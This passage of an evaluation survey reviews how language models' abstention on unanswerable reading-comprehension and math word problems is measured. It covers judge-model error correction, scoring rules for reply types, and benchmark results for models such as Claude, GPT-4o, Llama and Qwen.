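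To check the method, five people labelled replies to 520 questions. Agreement between the program and the people, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement), ranged from 0.76 for Llama 7B to 0.89 for GPT-4. Without the search for expressions, kappa was 0.70 for Llama 7B and 0.86 for GPT-4.

The program could still misclassify some replies. "We need to know the value" is one of the 24 sentences, so a reply that begins "We need to know the value of x" and then correctly finds it could count as an abstention. An ordinary solution that uses x along the way could also count as one. The reply "How much does an egg cost?" resembles none of the sentences and contains no algebra, so the program would probably fail to count it as an abstention.

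A judge model can recognise such a question for what it is. Kirichenko and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B the question, the reply and a long description of abstention, and it output yes or no for whether the reply abstained. They sampled 300 replies by GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, and several of the researchers labelled each reply independently and then discussed every disagreement. They used half of the replies to refine the judge and half to test it.

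The judge agreed with the human labels 88% of the time. It recognised 83% of the true abstentions, a share known as its sensitivity, and 86% of the replies it called abstentions really were. Together these figures imply that about 39% of the test replies were abstentions, and that the judge mistook about 9% of the others for abstentions. If a model's true abstention recall is r, the judge will therefore report about

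0.83r + 0.09(1 − r) = 0.09 + 0.74r.

GPT-4o, also tried as a judge, had almost the same accuracy, 89%, but made different errors. It detected only 77% of abstentions and misclassified about 2% of the other replies as abstentions.

| True abstention recall | Reported with Llama 3.1 8B as judge | Reported with GPT-4o as judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9% | 2% |
| 20% | 24% | 17% |
| 50% | 46% | 40% |
| 80% | 68% | 62% |
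| 100% | 83% | 77% |

The Llama judge overestimates recall for models whose true recall is below about 35% and underestimates it for models above that level. A perfect model would appear to give unsupported answers to 17% of unanswerable questions. The judge also shrinks differences between models, so a true gap of 20 points appears as 15 points.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend reversing this calculation. If m is the reported rate and specificity is the share of non-abstentions that the judge labels correctly (here about 0.91), then

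corrected recall = (m + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

The correction raises a reported 60% to 69%, but its accuracy depends on the human check it is based on. With about 59 true abstentions among the 150 test replies, Lee and colleagues' method gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 60% to 80%, even with unlimited test questions. People would have to label more replies to narrow that interval.

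Applying the correction to word problems is risky for two reasons. All 300 replies in the check came from the general-domain datasets, so the judge's error rates on mathematics are unknown. The judge's prompt also includes the label for whether the model should abstain, with a warning that the label may be wrong. If the label biases the judge, the judge will count doubtful replies as abstentions on unanswerable questions and miss some abstentions on answerable ones, which makes the drop look smaller.

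Judge models can share the same mistakes, so agreement among them is no substitute for a human check. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026), a study of models that use web search, three judges agreed with one another on 92.3% of abstention labels, but agreement with human labels was 84%.

A narrower question may be easier to judge. Xiros and colleagues asked their judge only whether a model treated a problem as solved or unsolvable. On 100 replies, the judge's kappa with each of two human annotators was 0.94, nearly as high as the 0.96 between the annotators.

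Judge errors that differ between model families are especially harmful. Suppose two models both abstain on 60% of unanswerable questions, but one writes "I don't know" and the other asks a question. If the judge recognises 90% of the first model's abstentions and 80% of the second's, and mistakes 5% of other replies for abstentions, it will report rates of 56% and 50%, a six-point gap that comes entirely from the judge. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) advises researchers to justify applying one set of error rates to several models, and warns that a small bias can decide which of two nearly equal models appears better.

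### Which replies earn credit

However accurate the judge is, scoring requires a rule for what to count. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces the Missing-Premise Benchmark (MPB), 274 problems checked by human experts, and sorts replies into five types. In one problem, Olivia attempts all ten questions in a contest and scores 29. The original version awards 5 points for a correct answer and deducts 2 for a wrong one, so she got 7 right. The MPB version omits both point values, which leaves more than one possible answer. If a correct answer earned 12 points and a wrong one lost 1, for example, she would have got only 3 right.

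| Reply type | Invented reply to the MPB version | MPB score |
|---|---|---|
| Silent hallucination | Olivia got 7 right. | 0 |
| Explicit assumption | Assuming 5 points for a correct answer and a loss of 2 for a wrong one, she got 7 right. | 25 |
| Abstention | The problem doesn't give enough information to tell. | 50 |
| Conditional answer | If a correct answer earns a points and a wrong one costs b, she got (29 + 10b) ÷ (a + b) right. | 75 |
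| Request for the premise | How many points does a correct answer earn, and how many does a wrong one cost? | 100 |

Tong and colleagues rank a request for the missing information highest because it is the most direct way to get it. They present the ranking as a preference, and it won't suit every use. A formula is more helpful than a question when nobody can reply, such as when a program works through thousands of problems overnight.

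Suppose a model answers 80% of answerable problems correctly and gives 100 replies to unanswerable ones: 40 silent hallucinations, 20 explicit assumptions, 10 plain abstentions, 20 conditional answers and 10 requests.

| Replies that count as abstaining | Abstention recall | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| Plain abstentions | 10% | 70 |
| Plain abstentions and requests | 20% | 60 |
| The same, and conditional answers | 40% | 40 |
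| The same, and explicit assumptions | 60% | 20 |

If an abstention is any reply without a definite answer, the third row counts as one, because a formula with two unknowns doesn't commit the model to a number. Sun and colleagues also credit formulas. Kirichenko and colleagues' judge prompt accepts clarifying questions and sufficiently clear caveats, so some explicit assumptions may pass as well. SOOHAK, a mathematics benchmark described in The Decoder's *New math benchmark reveals AI models confidently solve problems that have no solution*, is stricter. It gives credit only if the reply identifies the flaw, so "I don't know" would earn none.

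The same 100 replies have an average MPB score of 35, but this does not mean that recall is 35%. An average of 50 could come from a model that always says the information is insufficient, or from one that asks for the missing premise half the time and invents an answer the other half. Readers need the share of each reply type to tell these two models apart.

Tong and colleagues also scored several models on UMWP in two ways. A version of Qwen3-8B trained only on answerable problems averaged 8.84 on the five-type scale but 74.11 on a simple measure of whether it abstained. The scoring rule may not explain the whole gap, because for the simple measure they also told the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer.

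The scoring rule can explain only part of the gap. Every type of reply except silent hallucination earns at least 25 points, so an average of 8.84 means that at most 35% of the replies were of another type. Even with full credit for all of those, the score would be at most 35%, so the added instruction must have accounted for at least 39 points.

### The final answer and the working

Reasoning models often express doubt in their working and then give a definite answer. Xue and colleagues score the working and the final answer separately. With the ordinary prompt, DeepSeek R1 scored 59.8% for its working on unsolvable problems and 0.0% for its final answers. Scoring only the working would put its drop at 14 points instead of 75.

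The final answer is a better basis for the main figure than the model's reasoning, since users are likely to act on the answer. The reasoning is also harder to score, because models trained to question themselves express doubt even on answerable problems. Kirichenko and colleagues score only the final answer by default, and found that their abstention labels became less precise when the judge saw the reasoning.

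When researchers do score the working, they need a rule for replies that change direction. The judge in *More Capable, Less Faithful* (2026), which tests models on ReliableMath in English, French and Greek, labels each reply by its dominant verdict. Xiros and colleagues also describe their labels as the dominant behaviour, but they instruct their judge to label the model's final position. A reply could get a different label under each rule if the model tries for three pages to solve a problem and concludes in the last line that it can't be solved.

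Length limits also make some replies hard to score. With the ordinary prompt, R1-Distill-Qwen 14B wrote an average of about 6,500 tokens (words or pieces of words) on solvable problems and 17,000 on unsolvable ones, so a limit of 10,000 would cut off far more of the unsolvable attempts. A cut-off reply contains neither an abstention nor an answer, so counting it as an abstention would give the model undeserved credit, and counting it as an unsupported answer would penalize it unfairly. Kirichenko and colleagues avoid most such cases by stopping the model's reasoning after 4,000 tokens and making it give a final answer.

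### The minimum to state with a result

A reader needs at least the following to interpret a reported drop or compare it with another:

- **Model and test:** the exact model version, its reasoning setting, the test date, and the number of answerable and unanswerable questions.
- **Prompt:** the full wording, including any phrase or option for abstaining, and whether both kinds of question came with the same prompt.
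- **Credit:** which reply types count as abstaining, whether the score covers the working, and what happens to empty or cut-off replies.
- **Recognition:** the phrase list or judge model, and how often it agrees with people on replies from the same kind of task. For a judge, this means its sensitivity and specificity for each model tested, and whether the published rates include a correction.
- **Rates:** answerable accuracy, abstention recall and false abstention separately, with confidence intervals that include the uncertainty about the judge.

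## How large the drop is on reading comprehension

When their instructions allow it, the best models tested in 2026 abstain on about nine in ten of SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions, while some smaller models abstain on only half. The most detailed counts come from SAGE-QA (Sekharan et al., November 2026), which tested five models on the same 10,000 questions, about half of them unanswerable. Two of them, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, are large commercial models whose parameters are private. The other three, Meta's Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.3 70B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, are open-weight models, which anyone can download. The number before the B gives the approximate size in billions of parameters.

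### Five models on SQuAD 2.0

All five models received the same instructions, which told them to return an empty pair of brackets if the passage didn't support an answer, so the results don't show how the models behave with an ordinary prompt. An automatic optimiser wrote the instructions, and Sekharan and colleagues chose them because they beat several alternatives in a pilot, including three prompts written by people. The chosen instructions may still suit some models better than others.

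| Model | Answerable: exact match / other answer / abstained | Unanswerable: abstained / answered | Abstention recall | False abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3,937 / 888 / 165 | 4,584 / 426 | 91.5% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4,220 / 599 / 171 | 4,446 / 564 | 88.7% | 3.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3,576 / 1,294 / 120 | 3,563 / 1,447 | 71.1% | 2.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 3,610 / 1,268 / 112 | 3,018 / 1,992 | 60.2% | 2.2% |
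| Llama 3 8B | 3,236 / 1,647 / 107 | 2,452 / 2,558 | 48.9% | 2.1% |

Llama 3 8B gave six times as many unsupported answers as Claude. Claude's abstention recall was 43 points higher, but its false abstention rate was only about one point higher, so it was much better at distinguishing answerable and unanswerable questions, not just more cautious in general. With about 5,000 unanswerable questions, the sampling error on each recall figure is at most 1.4 points either way, and even the 2.8-point gap between Claude and Gemini is unlikely to be chance.

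The five models in the table differ in size and age, so the gaps between them don't show that one company's training recipe is better than another's. Open-weight models can also do well. Zhang and colleagues found almost no drop for Gemma 4 31B on their edited passages. SQuAD 2.0's validation questions and their labels are public, so some of the models may have seen them in training. The study also leaves out the newest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which may do better.

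### Why the drop can be positive or negative

The size of the drop, and even its sign, also depends on what counts as success on an answerable question. Exact match counts only answers whose wording matches a reference answer, while a looser score counts any attempt to answer, right or wrong.

| Model | Exact match on answerable questions | Drop | Any attempt on answerable questions | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
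| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.9% | −12.6 | 96.7% | 5.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.6% | −4.2 | 96.6% | 7.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 71.7% | 0.5 | 97.6% | 26.5 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 72.3% | 12.1 | 97.8% | 37.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 64.8% | 15.9 | 97.9% | 48.9 |

Under exact match, Claude and Gemini do better on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones. This is mainly because a correct answer scores zero unless it matches one of a few phrases chosen by people, whereas an abstention is just a pair of brackets, which a model can hardly word wrongly. Sekharan and colleagues give the example of a passage about the travelling salesman problem, the problem of finding a short route through a set of places. One question asks for an instance of the problem that the solution to another instance doesn't help with. The reference answers are all phrases from the passage, such as "a round trip through all sites in Milan".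 A model that replies "finding a round trip of at most 10 km visiting every site in Milan" is right but scores zero.

Counting any attempt as a success instead overstates accuracy on answerable questions, because some attempts are wrong. A model's real accuracy on these questions lies between the two scores, so if the dataset's labels are right, its real drop lies between the two drops calculated from them. For Claude, that range is −12.6 to 5.2 points.

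Where a model falls in its range depends on how many of its non-matching answers are correct. Claude's drop is positive if more than 71% of its 888 non-matching answers are correct, and Gemini's is positive if more than 35% of its 599 are. When Sekharan and colleagues had a judge model recheck these answers, its verdict varied a great deal with the criterion it applied. The two smaller open-weight models have drops of at least 12 and 16 points whichever score is used, so rechecking their answers could not change the sign. Llama 3.3 70B's drop is also positive, but could be anywhere from half a point to 26.5 points.

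The order of the five models is the same under both scores, and is more reliable than the size of any one drop. Under exact match, Claude's drop is 8.4 points smaller than Gemini's, but this overstates Claude's advantage. Only 2.8 of those points come from better abstention, and the other 5.7 come from matching fewer reference answers. (The parts don't add up exactly because of rounding.) On all 10,000 questions, Gemini scored 86.7% and Claude 85.2%. People scored 86.8% on SQuAD 2.0's official test, which uses different questions.

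Exact match also makes an early result for ChatGPT hard to interpret. According to Sekharan and colleagues, Bahak and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model then behind ChatGPT, in 2023. It scored 44.4% on SQuAD 1.1, where every question is answerable, and 18.1% on SQuAD 2.0. Bahak and colleagues attributed the fall to unsupported answers, but these can explain only part of it. Unsupported answers were certainly common. If half of the SQuAD 2.0 questions were unanswerable, as in the usual evaluation sets, the model abstained on at most 36% of them. But if it had answered every unanswerable question and kept its 44.4% on the rest, it would still have scored 22%. It must also have matched fewer reference answers on the answerable half, perhaps because of the prompt or the length of its replies.

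### What training on SQuAD 2.0 changes

Sekharan and colleagues also fine-tuned the three open-weight models, training them further with one pass through 87,000 questions from SQuAD 2.0's training set. About half of these questions were unanswerable, and none were among the 10,000 test questions.

| Model | Exact match on answerable questions | Abstention recall | Drop under exact match | Drop counting any attempt |
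|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 64.8% → 93.8% | 48.9% → 88.1% | 15.9 → 5.7 | 48.9 → at most 11.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 71.7% → 93.9% | 71.1% → 94.6% | 0.5 → −0.7 | 26.5 → at most 5.4 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 72.3% → 80.9% | 60.2% → 94.0% | 12.1 → −13.0 | 37.5 → at most 6.0 |

The last column gives only upper limits because the study doesn't separate false abstentions from non-matching answers for the fine-tuned models. A model can attempt at most 100% of the answerable questions, so the drop can't exceed 100 minus the abstention recall. Training removed at least 37 of the 49 points in Llama 3 8B's drop and brought that model, a small one from 2024, almost level with Gemini 3.1 Pro in abstention recall.

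It is less clear how much the training harmed performance on answerable questions. The two Llama models missed only about 6% of these questions afterwards, so they can't have wrongly abstained on more than that. But gpt-oss-20b still missed 951, or 19%. The training made it far too cautious if most of those misses were abstentions, but did little harm if most were correct answers worded differently.

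These models can learn to abstain on SQuAD 2.0, but the results don't show that they have learned to check whether any text supports an answer. Crowdworkers wrote the training and test questions in the same way, so a model can learn which kinds of change the crowdworkers favoured, how often to abstain and how short a reference answer tends to be. Learning the length of answers probably explains much of the rise in exact match. Asai and Choi's classifier, which was given only the questions, did far worse, so the fine-tuned models must have compared the question with the passage rather than relying only on clues in the question's wording.

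A better test of general skill would be to train on one dataset and test on another. Sekharan and colleagues didn't do this, but a related experiment suggests that part of the gain would disappear. *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (Lavi, Milo and Geva, 2025) used the internal activity of Llama 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B to train a simple classifier to predict whether a question was answerable. The questions came from four reading datasets, including SQuAD 2.0. The classifier detected about 87% of the unanswerable questions when tested on new questions from the dataset it had trained on, but its recall fell by an average of 30.2% on the other datasets.

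The evidence is indirect, because the classifier only uses a model's activity, whereas fine-tuning changes the model itself. A second method, which averages the difference in activity between answerable and unanswerable questions, lost only 7.4% on unfamiliar datasets. Some of the signal about missing information in the models' activity therefore carries over, and a fine-tuned model might use it. Only a test on other datasets would show how much of Llama 3 8B's 88% would remain.

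Training on SQuAD 2.0 doesn't always lead to such high recall either. *Contrastive On-Policy Distillation via Dual-Branch Supervision* (2026) describes a method for training a student model with a strong and a weak teacher. After training on SQuAD 2.0, the correct abstention rate on the full validation set of 11,873 questions was 71.6% for a Qwen3 model and 73.0% for a Llama model. These were the best results among the teacher-based methods in the comparison, but they are well below the 88–95% in the table above. The amount of training data may be one reason. The Qwen3 model was trained on 8,080 questions and the Llama model on 16,359, all chosen because the weak teacher failed on them and the strong one sometimes succeeded. Only 27% of the Qwen3 model's questions were unanswerable.

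### Questions with no passage at all

SQuAD 2.0 always supplies a passage that looks relevant, but models fail in a different way when they have nothing to read. One task at SemEval-2026, an annual competition for language systems, asked teams to answer the last question in a conversation using only the passages provided. *RaguTeam at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (Bondarenko, Derunets and colleagues, 2026) describes the winning entry and reports how often three individual models abstained on the 97 unanswerable questions, none of which came with passages.

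| Model | Abstention recall | Quality score on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 79.4% | 0.78 |
| Meno-Lite-0.1 (7B) | 54% | 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 23.7% | 0.78 |

The quality score combines similarity to a reference answer with faithfulness to the passages. It isn't an accuracy, so subtracting abstention recall from it wouldn't give a drop in percentage points. But Claude 4.5 Haiku and Qwen2.5-32B had the same quality score on answerable questions and differed by 56 points in abstention recall, so a model that answers well doesn't necessarily abstain well.

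Qwen2.5-32B answered 74 of the 97 questions, even though one of the four worked examples in its prompt showed the assistant declining to answer when the user's message stated that there were no documents. Some of its answers may have been true. The question in that example, for instance, asks whether two Red Hat software products are the same, which a model could know from its training. But the rules required answers to come from the documents, and Bondarenko and colleagues report that the model often made things up.

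The team developed Meno-Lite-0.1 from a 7B version of Qwen2.5. Its better recall may come partly from training on the competition's practice conversations, which raises the same doubt as fine-tuning on SQuAD 2.0. The wording of the instructions also mattered in this task. When the team revised the prompt to encourage the most helpful answer possible, the overall score on a sample of 96 questions fell from 0.757 to 0.648, mainly because the models abstained less.

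The winning entry used a program, rather than a model, to abstain. Whenever a question came without passages, the program replaced the reply with "I don't have an answer", which earned full marks on all 97 such questions. Bondarenko and colleagues criticise the test for allowing this, because a real search system usually returns irrelevant passages instead of none. A model that can detect missing passages may still give a wrong answer when a passage almost answers the question.

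gpt-oss-20b handles some kinds of unanswerable question better than others. *MTRAG-UN* (Rosenthal, Katsis and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 open-weight models on questions from 666 conversations. A question counted as unanswerable if the person writing the conversation could find no relevant passage. Most models did worse on these questions, but DeepSeek-V3 and the two gpt-oss models held up fairly well, because they often replied that they didn't have the information. On SQuAD 2.0, by contrast, gpt-oss-20b answered 40% of the unanswerable questions. It apparently has less trouble when the text is irrelevant or absent than when it contains a tempting wrong answer, although the two tests also used different prompts.

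Rosenthal and colleagues call their result a stark improvement on the year before. The earlier benchmark, *MTRAG* (2025), found that scores generally fell when a question was partly or wholly unanswerable, by amounts that varied widely between model families. None of the models it tested handled unanswerable questions well.

### Questions that take several steps

On MuSiQue's multi-step questions, small models tend to make the opposite mistake and abstain too often. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, tested ten models of 3 to 14 billion parameters on 1,000 questions each from SQuAD 2.0 and MuSiQue. They recorded whether the model was more likely to begin its reply with an answer or an abstention. This matched the full reply 97.6% of the time. They didn't check whether the answers were correct, so the drops below count any attempt at an answerable question as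 a success. The table shows the larger of the two models from each family.

| Model (2026 test) | SQuAD 2.0: answerable attempted / unanswerable abstained | Drop | MuSiQue: answerable attempted / unanswerable abstained | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 66.8% / 89.8% | −23.0 | 46.0% / 97.2% | −51.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 88.0% / 59.8% | 28.2 | 72.4% / 88.8% | −16.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.2% / 73.8% | −7.6 | 26.0% / 98.4% | −72.4 |
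| Ministral 3 14B | 95.4% / 48.2% | 47.2 | 86.4% / 79.4% | 7.0 |
| Phi-4 14B | 64.6% / 78.0% | −13.4 | 55.2% / 94.4% | −39.2 |

Nine of the ten models scored higher on MuSiQue's unanswerable questions than on its answerable ones. Llama 3.1 8B abstained on about 98% of the unanswerable questions, but it also abstained on 74% of the answerable ones, so missing information raised its abstention rate by only 24 points. Of the five models compared this way, Ministral 3 14B abstained on the smallest share of unanswerable questions but distinguished the two kinds of question best, with an abstention rate 66 points higher on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones.

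Models are probably more cautious on MuSiQue because they have to connect several facts to answer each question. A model that fails to connect them may treat one as missing and abstain, even when the text contains the answer. On unanswerable questions, the same failure counts as a correct response.

The SQuAD 2.0 columns also show how much a family's apparent drop depends on the set-up. Llama 3.1 8B abstained on 34% of answerable questions here, while the slightly older Llama 3 8B abstained on only 2% in the SAGE-QA study. If any attempt at an answerable question counts as correct, the drop was −8 points for Llama 3.1 and 49 for Llama 3. But both models abstained more often on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones, by 40 and 47 points respectively. So they told the two kinds of question apart about equally well, and most of the difference in the drop came from how readily they abstained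 overall. The model versions, prompts and methods of measurement all differed, so it is impossible to tell which of them caused the difference.

Results vary across datasets even with a single method. In 2025, Kirichenko and colleagues used the same judge to test models on 20 datasets, including SQuAD 2.0, MuSiQue and QASPER, which contains questions about research papers. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 32B had the highest average abstention recall, but no model was consistently ahead. Recall ranged from nearly perfect on a small set of questions with unknown answers to nearly zero on MediQ, which contains medical questions with details left out.

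## How large the drop is on word problems

Models that solve almost every answerable word problem often abstain on fewer than half of the unanswerable ones. In *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß, 2026), for example, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 98% of one set of answerable school problems but abstained on only 42% of the unanswerable ones. The drop can be much smaller, depending on the length of the problem, the kind of flaw, the prompt and the scoring rule. Changing any of these can also change which model does best.

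### TreeCut: removing one link from a chain of prices

TreeCut gives the cleanest comparison, because one program generates both the answerable and the unanswerable versions. Ouyang's program first draws a tree, a diagram of points joined by links. Every point except the starting point, or root, is a food item with a price. A link from the root to an item becomes a sentence stating the item's price, and a link between two items becomes a sentence relating their prices. In the sandwich problem, the path runs from the root to the burger, then to the scrambled eggs and finally to the BLT sandwich. The full problem also has a sentence relating the price of a pie to that of the burger, but a solver doesn't need it.

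A solver can work out the prices along the path one at a time, without solving simultaneous equations. The program keeps the arithmetic easy by using whole-dollar prices from $5 to $15 and multipliers of at most 3. To make a problem unanswerable, it removes the sentence that gives one link on the path, such as the link between the burger and the eggs. Only one path leads to each item, so the problem can't be solved without that sentence.

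The depth of a problem is the number of links from the root to the item in the question, which is three for the sandwich. Ouyang gave six models 100 problems of each kind at depths of 2, 4, 6 and 8, and told them in the prompt to reply "Answer: unknown" if the conditions were insufficient.

| Model (early 2025) | Depth 2: solved / recognised as unanswerable | Drop | Depth 8: solved / recognised as unanswerable | Drop | False abstention at depth 8 |
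|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 100% / 58% | 42 | 100% / 77% | 23 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 99% / 86% | 13 | 84% / 39% | 45 | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 95% / 78% | 17 | 76% / 37% | 39 | 7% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 95% / 39% | 56 | 68% / 16% | 52 | 8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68% / 21% | 47 | 5% / 16% | −11 | 12% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 87% / 15% | 72 | 7% / 7% | 0 | 10% |

The two smallest models could solve almost no problems at depth 8, so their drops there mean little. Removing a link raised Llama 3.1 8B's abstention rate by 4 points, from 12% to 16%, and Qwen2.5 7B abstained slightly less often when a link was missing. Qwen2.5 7B could still solve 87% of the answerable problems at depth 2, and its drop at that depth was the largest in the table.

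Between depth 2 and depth 8, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 15 points and its recognition by 47. Longer chains therefore reduced its ability to detect a missing link far more than its ability to follow a complete chain. Llama 3.1 70B shows the same pattern, with falls of 19 and 41 points.

Each rate comes from only 100 problems, so the sampling error can be as much as 10 points either way. The 2-point gap between GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B in recognising unanswerable problems at depth 8 is too small to show a real difference. But at depth 2, Llama 3.1 70B's recognition rate was 39 points higher than Qwen2.5 72B's, far too large a gap to be due to chance.

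The reasoning model o3-mini recognised 58% of unanswerable problems at depth 2, the shortest, and 77–82% at greater depths. Ouyang read 20 of its failures at depth 2, and in all of them o3-mini had treated a dish as costing the same at every restaurant in the problem. In one problem, a pizza and three lasagnas cost 48 dollars at Taste Good Cuisine, and the other sentences imply that a pizza costs 15 dollars at Urban Plate. o3-mini used the 15-dollar price at Taste Good Cuisine too and got 11 dollars for a lasagna. But the problem gives the price of a lasagna at Urban Plate as 6 dollars, so the answer contradicts the assumption that prices are the same at both restaurants.

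GPT-4o made a different kind of error in an example from Ouyang. It wrote all the equations correctly, then confused the price of a fruit tart at one restaurant with the price at another. This mistake gave it the equation it needed, and it never stated an assumption. Giving credit for stated assumptions would therefore help o3-mini but not GPT-4o.

To find out which problems are hardest, Ouyang gave GPT-4o 100 unanswerable problems in each of 20 settings. GPT-4o gave unsupported answers more often as depth increased, when the tree had side branches, like the pie, and when items had longer names, such as "a burger at Bistro Nice" instead of "a burger".

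The position of the missing link mattered too. At depth 8, GPT-4o gave unsupported answers to more than 60% of the problems when the gap was three to six links from the item in the question, and to more than 70% when it was five links away. The rate was below 50% when the gap was one, two or seven links away. This is probably because a gap in the middle leaves several usable sentences on both sides, so a model can do a lot of correct work before it reaches the missing step, although Ouyang didn't test this explanation. A gap one link away leaves only a single equation to follow back from the item in the question, and a gap seven links away leaves no starting price on the path.

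### UMWP: edited school problems in 2024 and 2026

UMWP uses more natural problems than TreeCut. Its 2,600 answerable questions come from four existing collections, about two-thirds of them from GSM8K. Sun and colleagues had two annotators edit problems from these collections to make another 2,600 that are unanswerable, and kept an edited problem only if three volunteers all agreed it had no answer.

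| What is wrong | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vague information | Jack received "some" emails in the morning; how many more came later in the day? | 49% |
| Missing information | Samanta has 8 more points than Mark, who has 50% more than Eric; what is their total? | 32% |
| Unrealistic condition | Faye places her pencils in −14 rows | 11% |
| No real question | A baker made and sold some cakes. "How many?" | 5% |
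| Question about something else | Joshua buys oranges; what is his profit on each apple? | 4% |

In 2024, GPT-4 had the best score of the 31 models that Sun and colleagues tested, an F1 of 85.24 against 93.16 for five human volunteers. This F1 measures how well a model separates the two kinds of problem, and ignores whether its answers to the answerable ones are correct. If r is abstention recall and f is the false abstention rate, then with equal numbers of each kind

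F1 = 2r ÷ (1 + r + f).

A program that always abstains would have an F1 score of 66.7. GPT-4's score implies a recall of at least 74%, but F1 alone isn't enough to calculate its drop. The prompt included an instruction to conclude that a problem couldn't be answered if information was missing or ambiguous.

In the original LLaMA series, F1 rose with every increase in model size under all three prompts that Sun and colleagues tried. Chat training also helped, since the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model did about as well as the original 65-billion-parameter LLaMA.

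The more recent results from Lachenmaier and colleagues cover almost the whole dataset. The researchers removed 89 answerable questions because the listed answers didn't clearly follow from the text. The prompt asked models to put their final answer in a box, and a reply to an unanswerable problem earned credit only if it was explicitly noncommittal and not a number. The last column shows how many of the failed replies to unanswerable problems mentioned that something was wrong.

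| Model (2026 test) | Solved | Abstained on unanswerable | Drop | Failed replies that mentioned a problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 97% | 45% | 52 | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% | 42% | 56 | 70% |
| GPT-4o | 97% | 41% | 56 | 60% |
| Mistral 7B | 85% | 40% | 45 | 47% |
| R1-Distill-Llama 70B | 95% | 18% | 77 | 53% |

Mistral 7B has the smallest drop only because it solved fewer of the answerable problems. R1-Distill-Llama 70B, a Llama model that DeepSeek trained to imitate its reasoning model R1, has by far the largest drop.

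Giving credit for mentioning the problem would change the size of the drops and how the models rank. Claude's recall would rise to about 82%, leaving a drop of 16 points, and GPT-4o's drop would be about 20 points. Phi-4 abstained most often under the strict rule, but its recall would be about 68%, level with Mistral 7B. These are rough estimates, because the classifier that found the mentions was right only 75% of the time.

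The prompt also has a large effect. Saadat and colleagues used the same dataset in a multiple-choice test with an "I Don't Know" option, and GPT-4o's abstention recall was at least 95%. Lachenmaier and colleagues asked for free-form answers in a box and found a recall of 41%. The versions of GPT-4o may have differed, but the "I Don't Know" option and the instruction to use it probably account for most of the gap.

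A follow-up question from the user didn't reliably help. Lachenmaier and colleagues replied to every answer with "Are you sure?" or a more pointed version. GPT-4o and Phi-4 kept about three-quarters or more of their unsupported answers. R1-Distill-Llama 70B withdrew about half of its unsupported answers, but it also gave up many correct answers to answerable problems. After a plain "Are you sure?", its abstention recall rose from 18% to somewhere between 53% and 59% and its accuracy fell from 95% to about 57%, so its drop almost disappeared.

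Recall can be even lower after training on answerable problems alone. Tong and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B this way, and the models averaged 8.84 and 10.38 on the five-type scale. An abstention earns at least 50 points, so the models can have abstained on at most 18% and 21% of UMWP's unanswerable problems, respectively. The two models solved 94% and 95% of GSM8K. Because Tong and colleagues did this training themselves, the results may not apply to the Qwen3 models that Alibaba released.

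### Problems with impossible conditions

*Large Language Models Struggle with Unreasonability in Math Problems* (Ma, Dai and colleagues, 2026) introduces the Unreasonable Math Problems benchmark. It pairs each of 1,129 flawed problems with the original, taken from GSM8K, MATH or one of two competitions. In one original, Zaid earns 6,000 dollars, spends two-thirds on rent, donates a quarter of the rest and gives a daughter 700 dollars, which leaves 800 dollars. The flawed version changes the quarter to three-quarters, which leaves Zaid with −200 dollars.

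Only about 12% of the problems leave out a necessary quantity, if the published shares are weighted by the number of problems from each source. About 39% rest on an impossible assumption, 29% contain a contradiction, 15% misuse units and 6% describe an illogical situation. The paper's own total for missing quantities, 8.1%, is an average that counts 19 problems from one competition as much as 682 from GSM8K. The benchmark's first version, *Large Language Models Are Unconscious of Unreasonability in Math Problems* (Ma, Dai and colleagues, 2024), includes a problem that misuses units by having a car drive at 60 square miles per hour.

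A judge model gave each reply 1 point for identifying and explaining the flaw, half a point for partly doing so and nothing for missing it. The table shows the average as a score out of 100 for ten of the 19 models.

| Model | Originals solved | Score on flawed versions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 (reasoning) | 94.2% | 89.1 | 5.1 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 95.9% | 81.5 | 14.4 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 32B | 93.1% | 73.8 | 19.3 |
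| R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 87.7% | 63.0 | 24.7 |
| GPT-4o | 86.3% | 60.7 | 25.6 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 93.5% | 59.4 | 34.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.8% | 53.8 | 32.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.8% | 42.9 | 42.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 89.4% | 26.7 | 62.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.4% | 21.8 | 49.6 |

The difference isn't quite a drop, because partial explanations earn half points. GPT-4o's score of 60.7 could mean that it fully explained the flaw in 61% of the problems and missed it in the rest, or that it fully explained 21% and partly explained all the others. Grok 3's score is less ambiguous, because the model must have fully explained the flaw in at least 78% of the problems.

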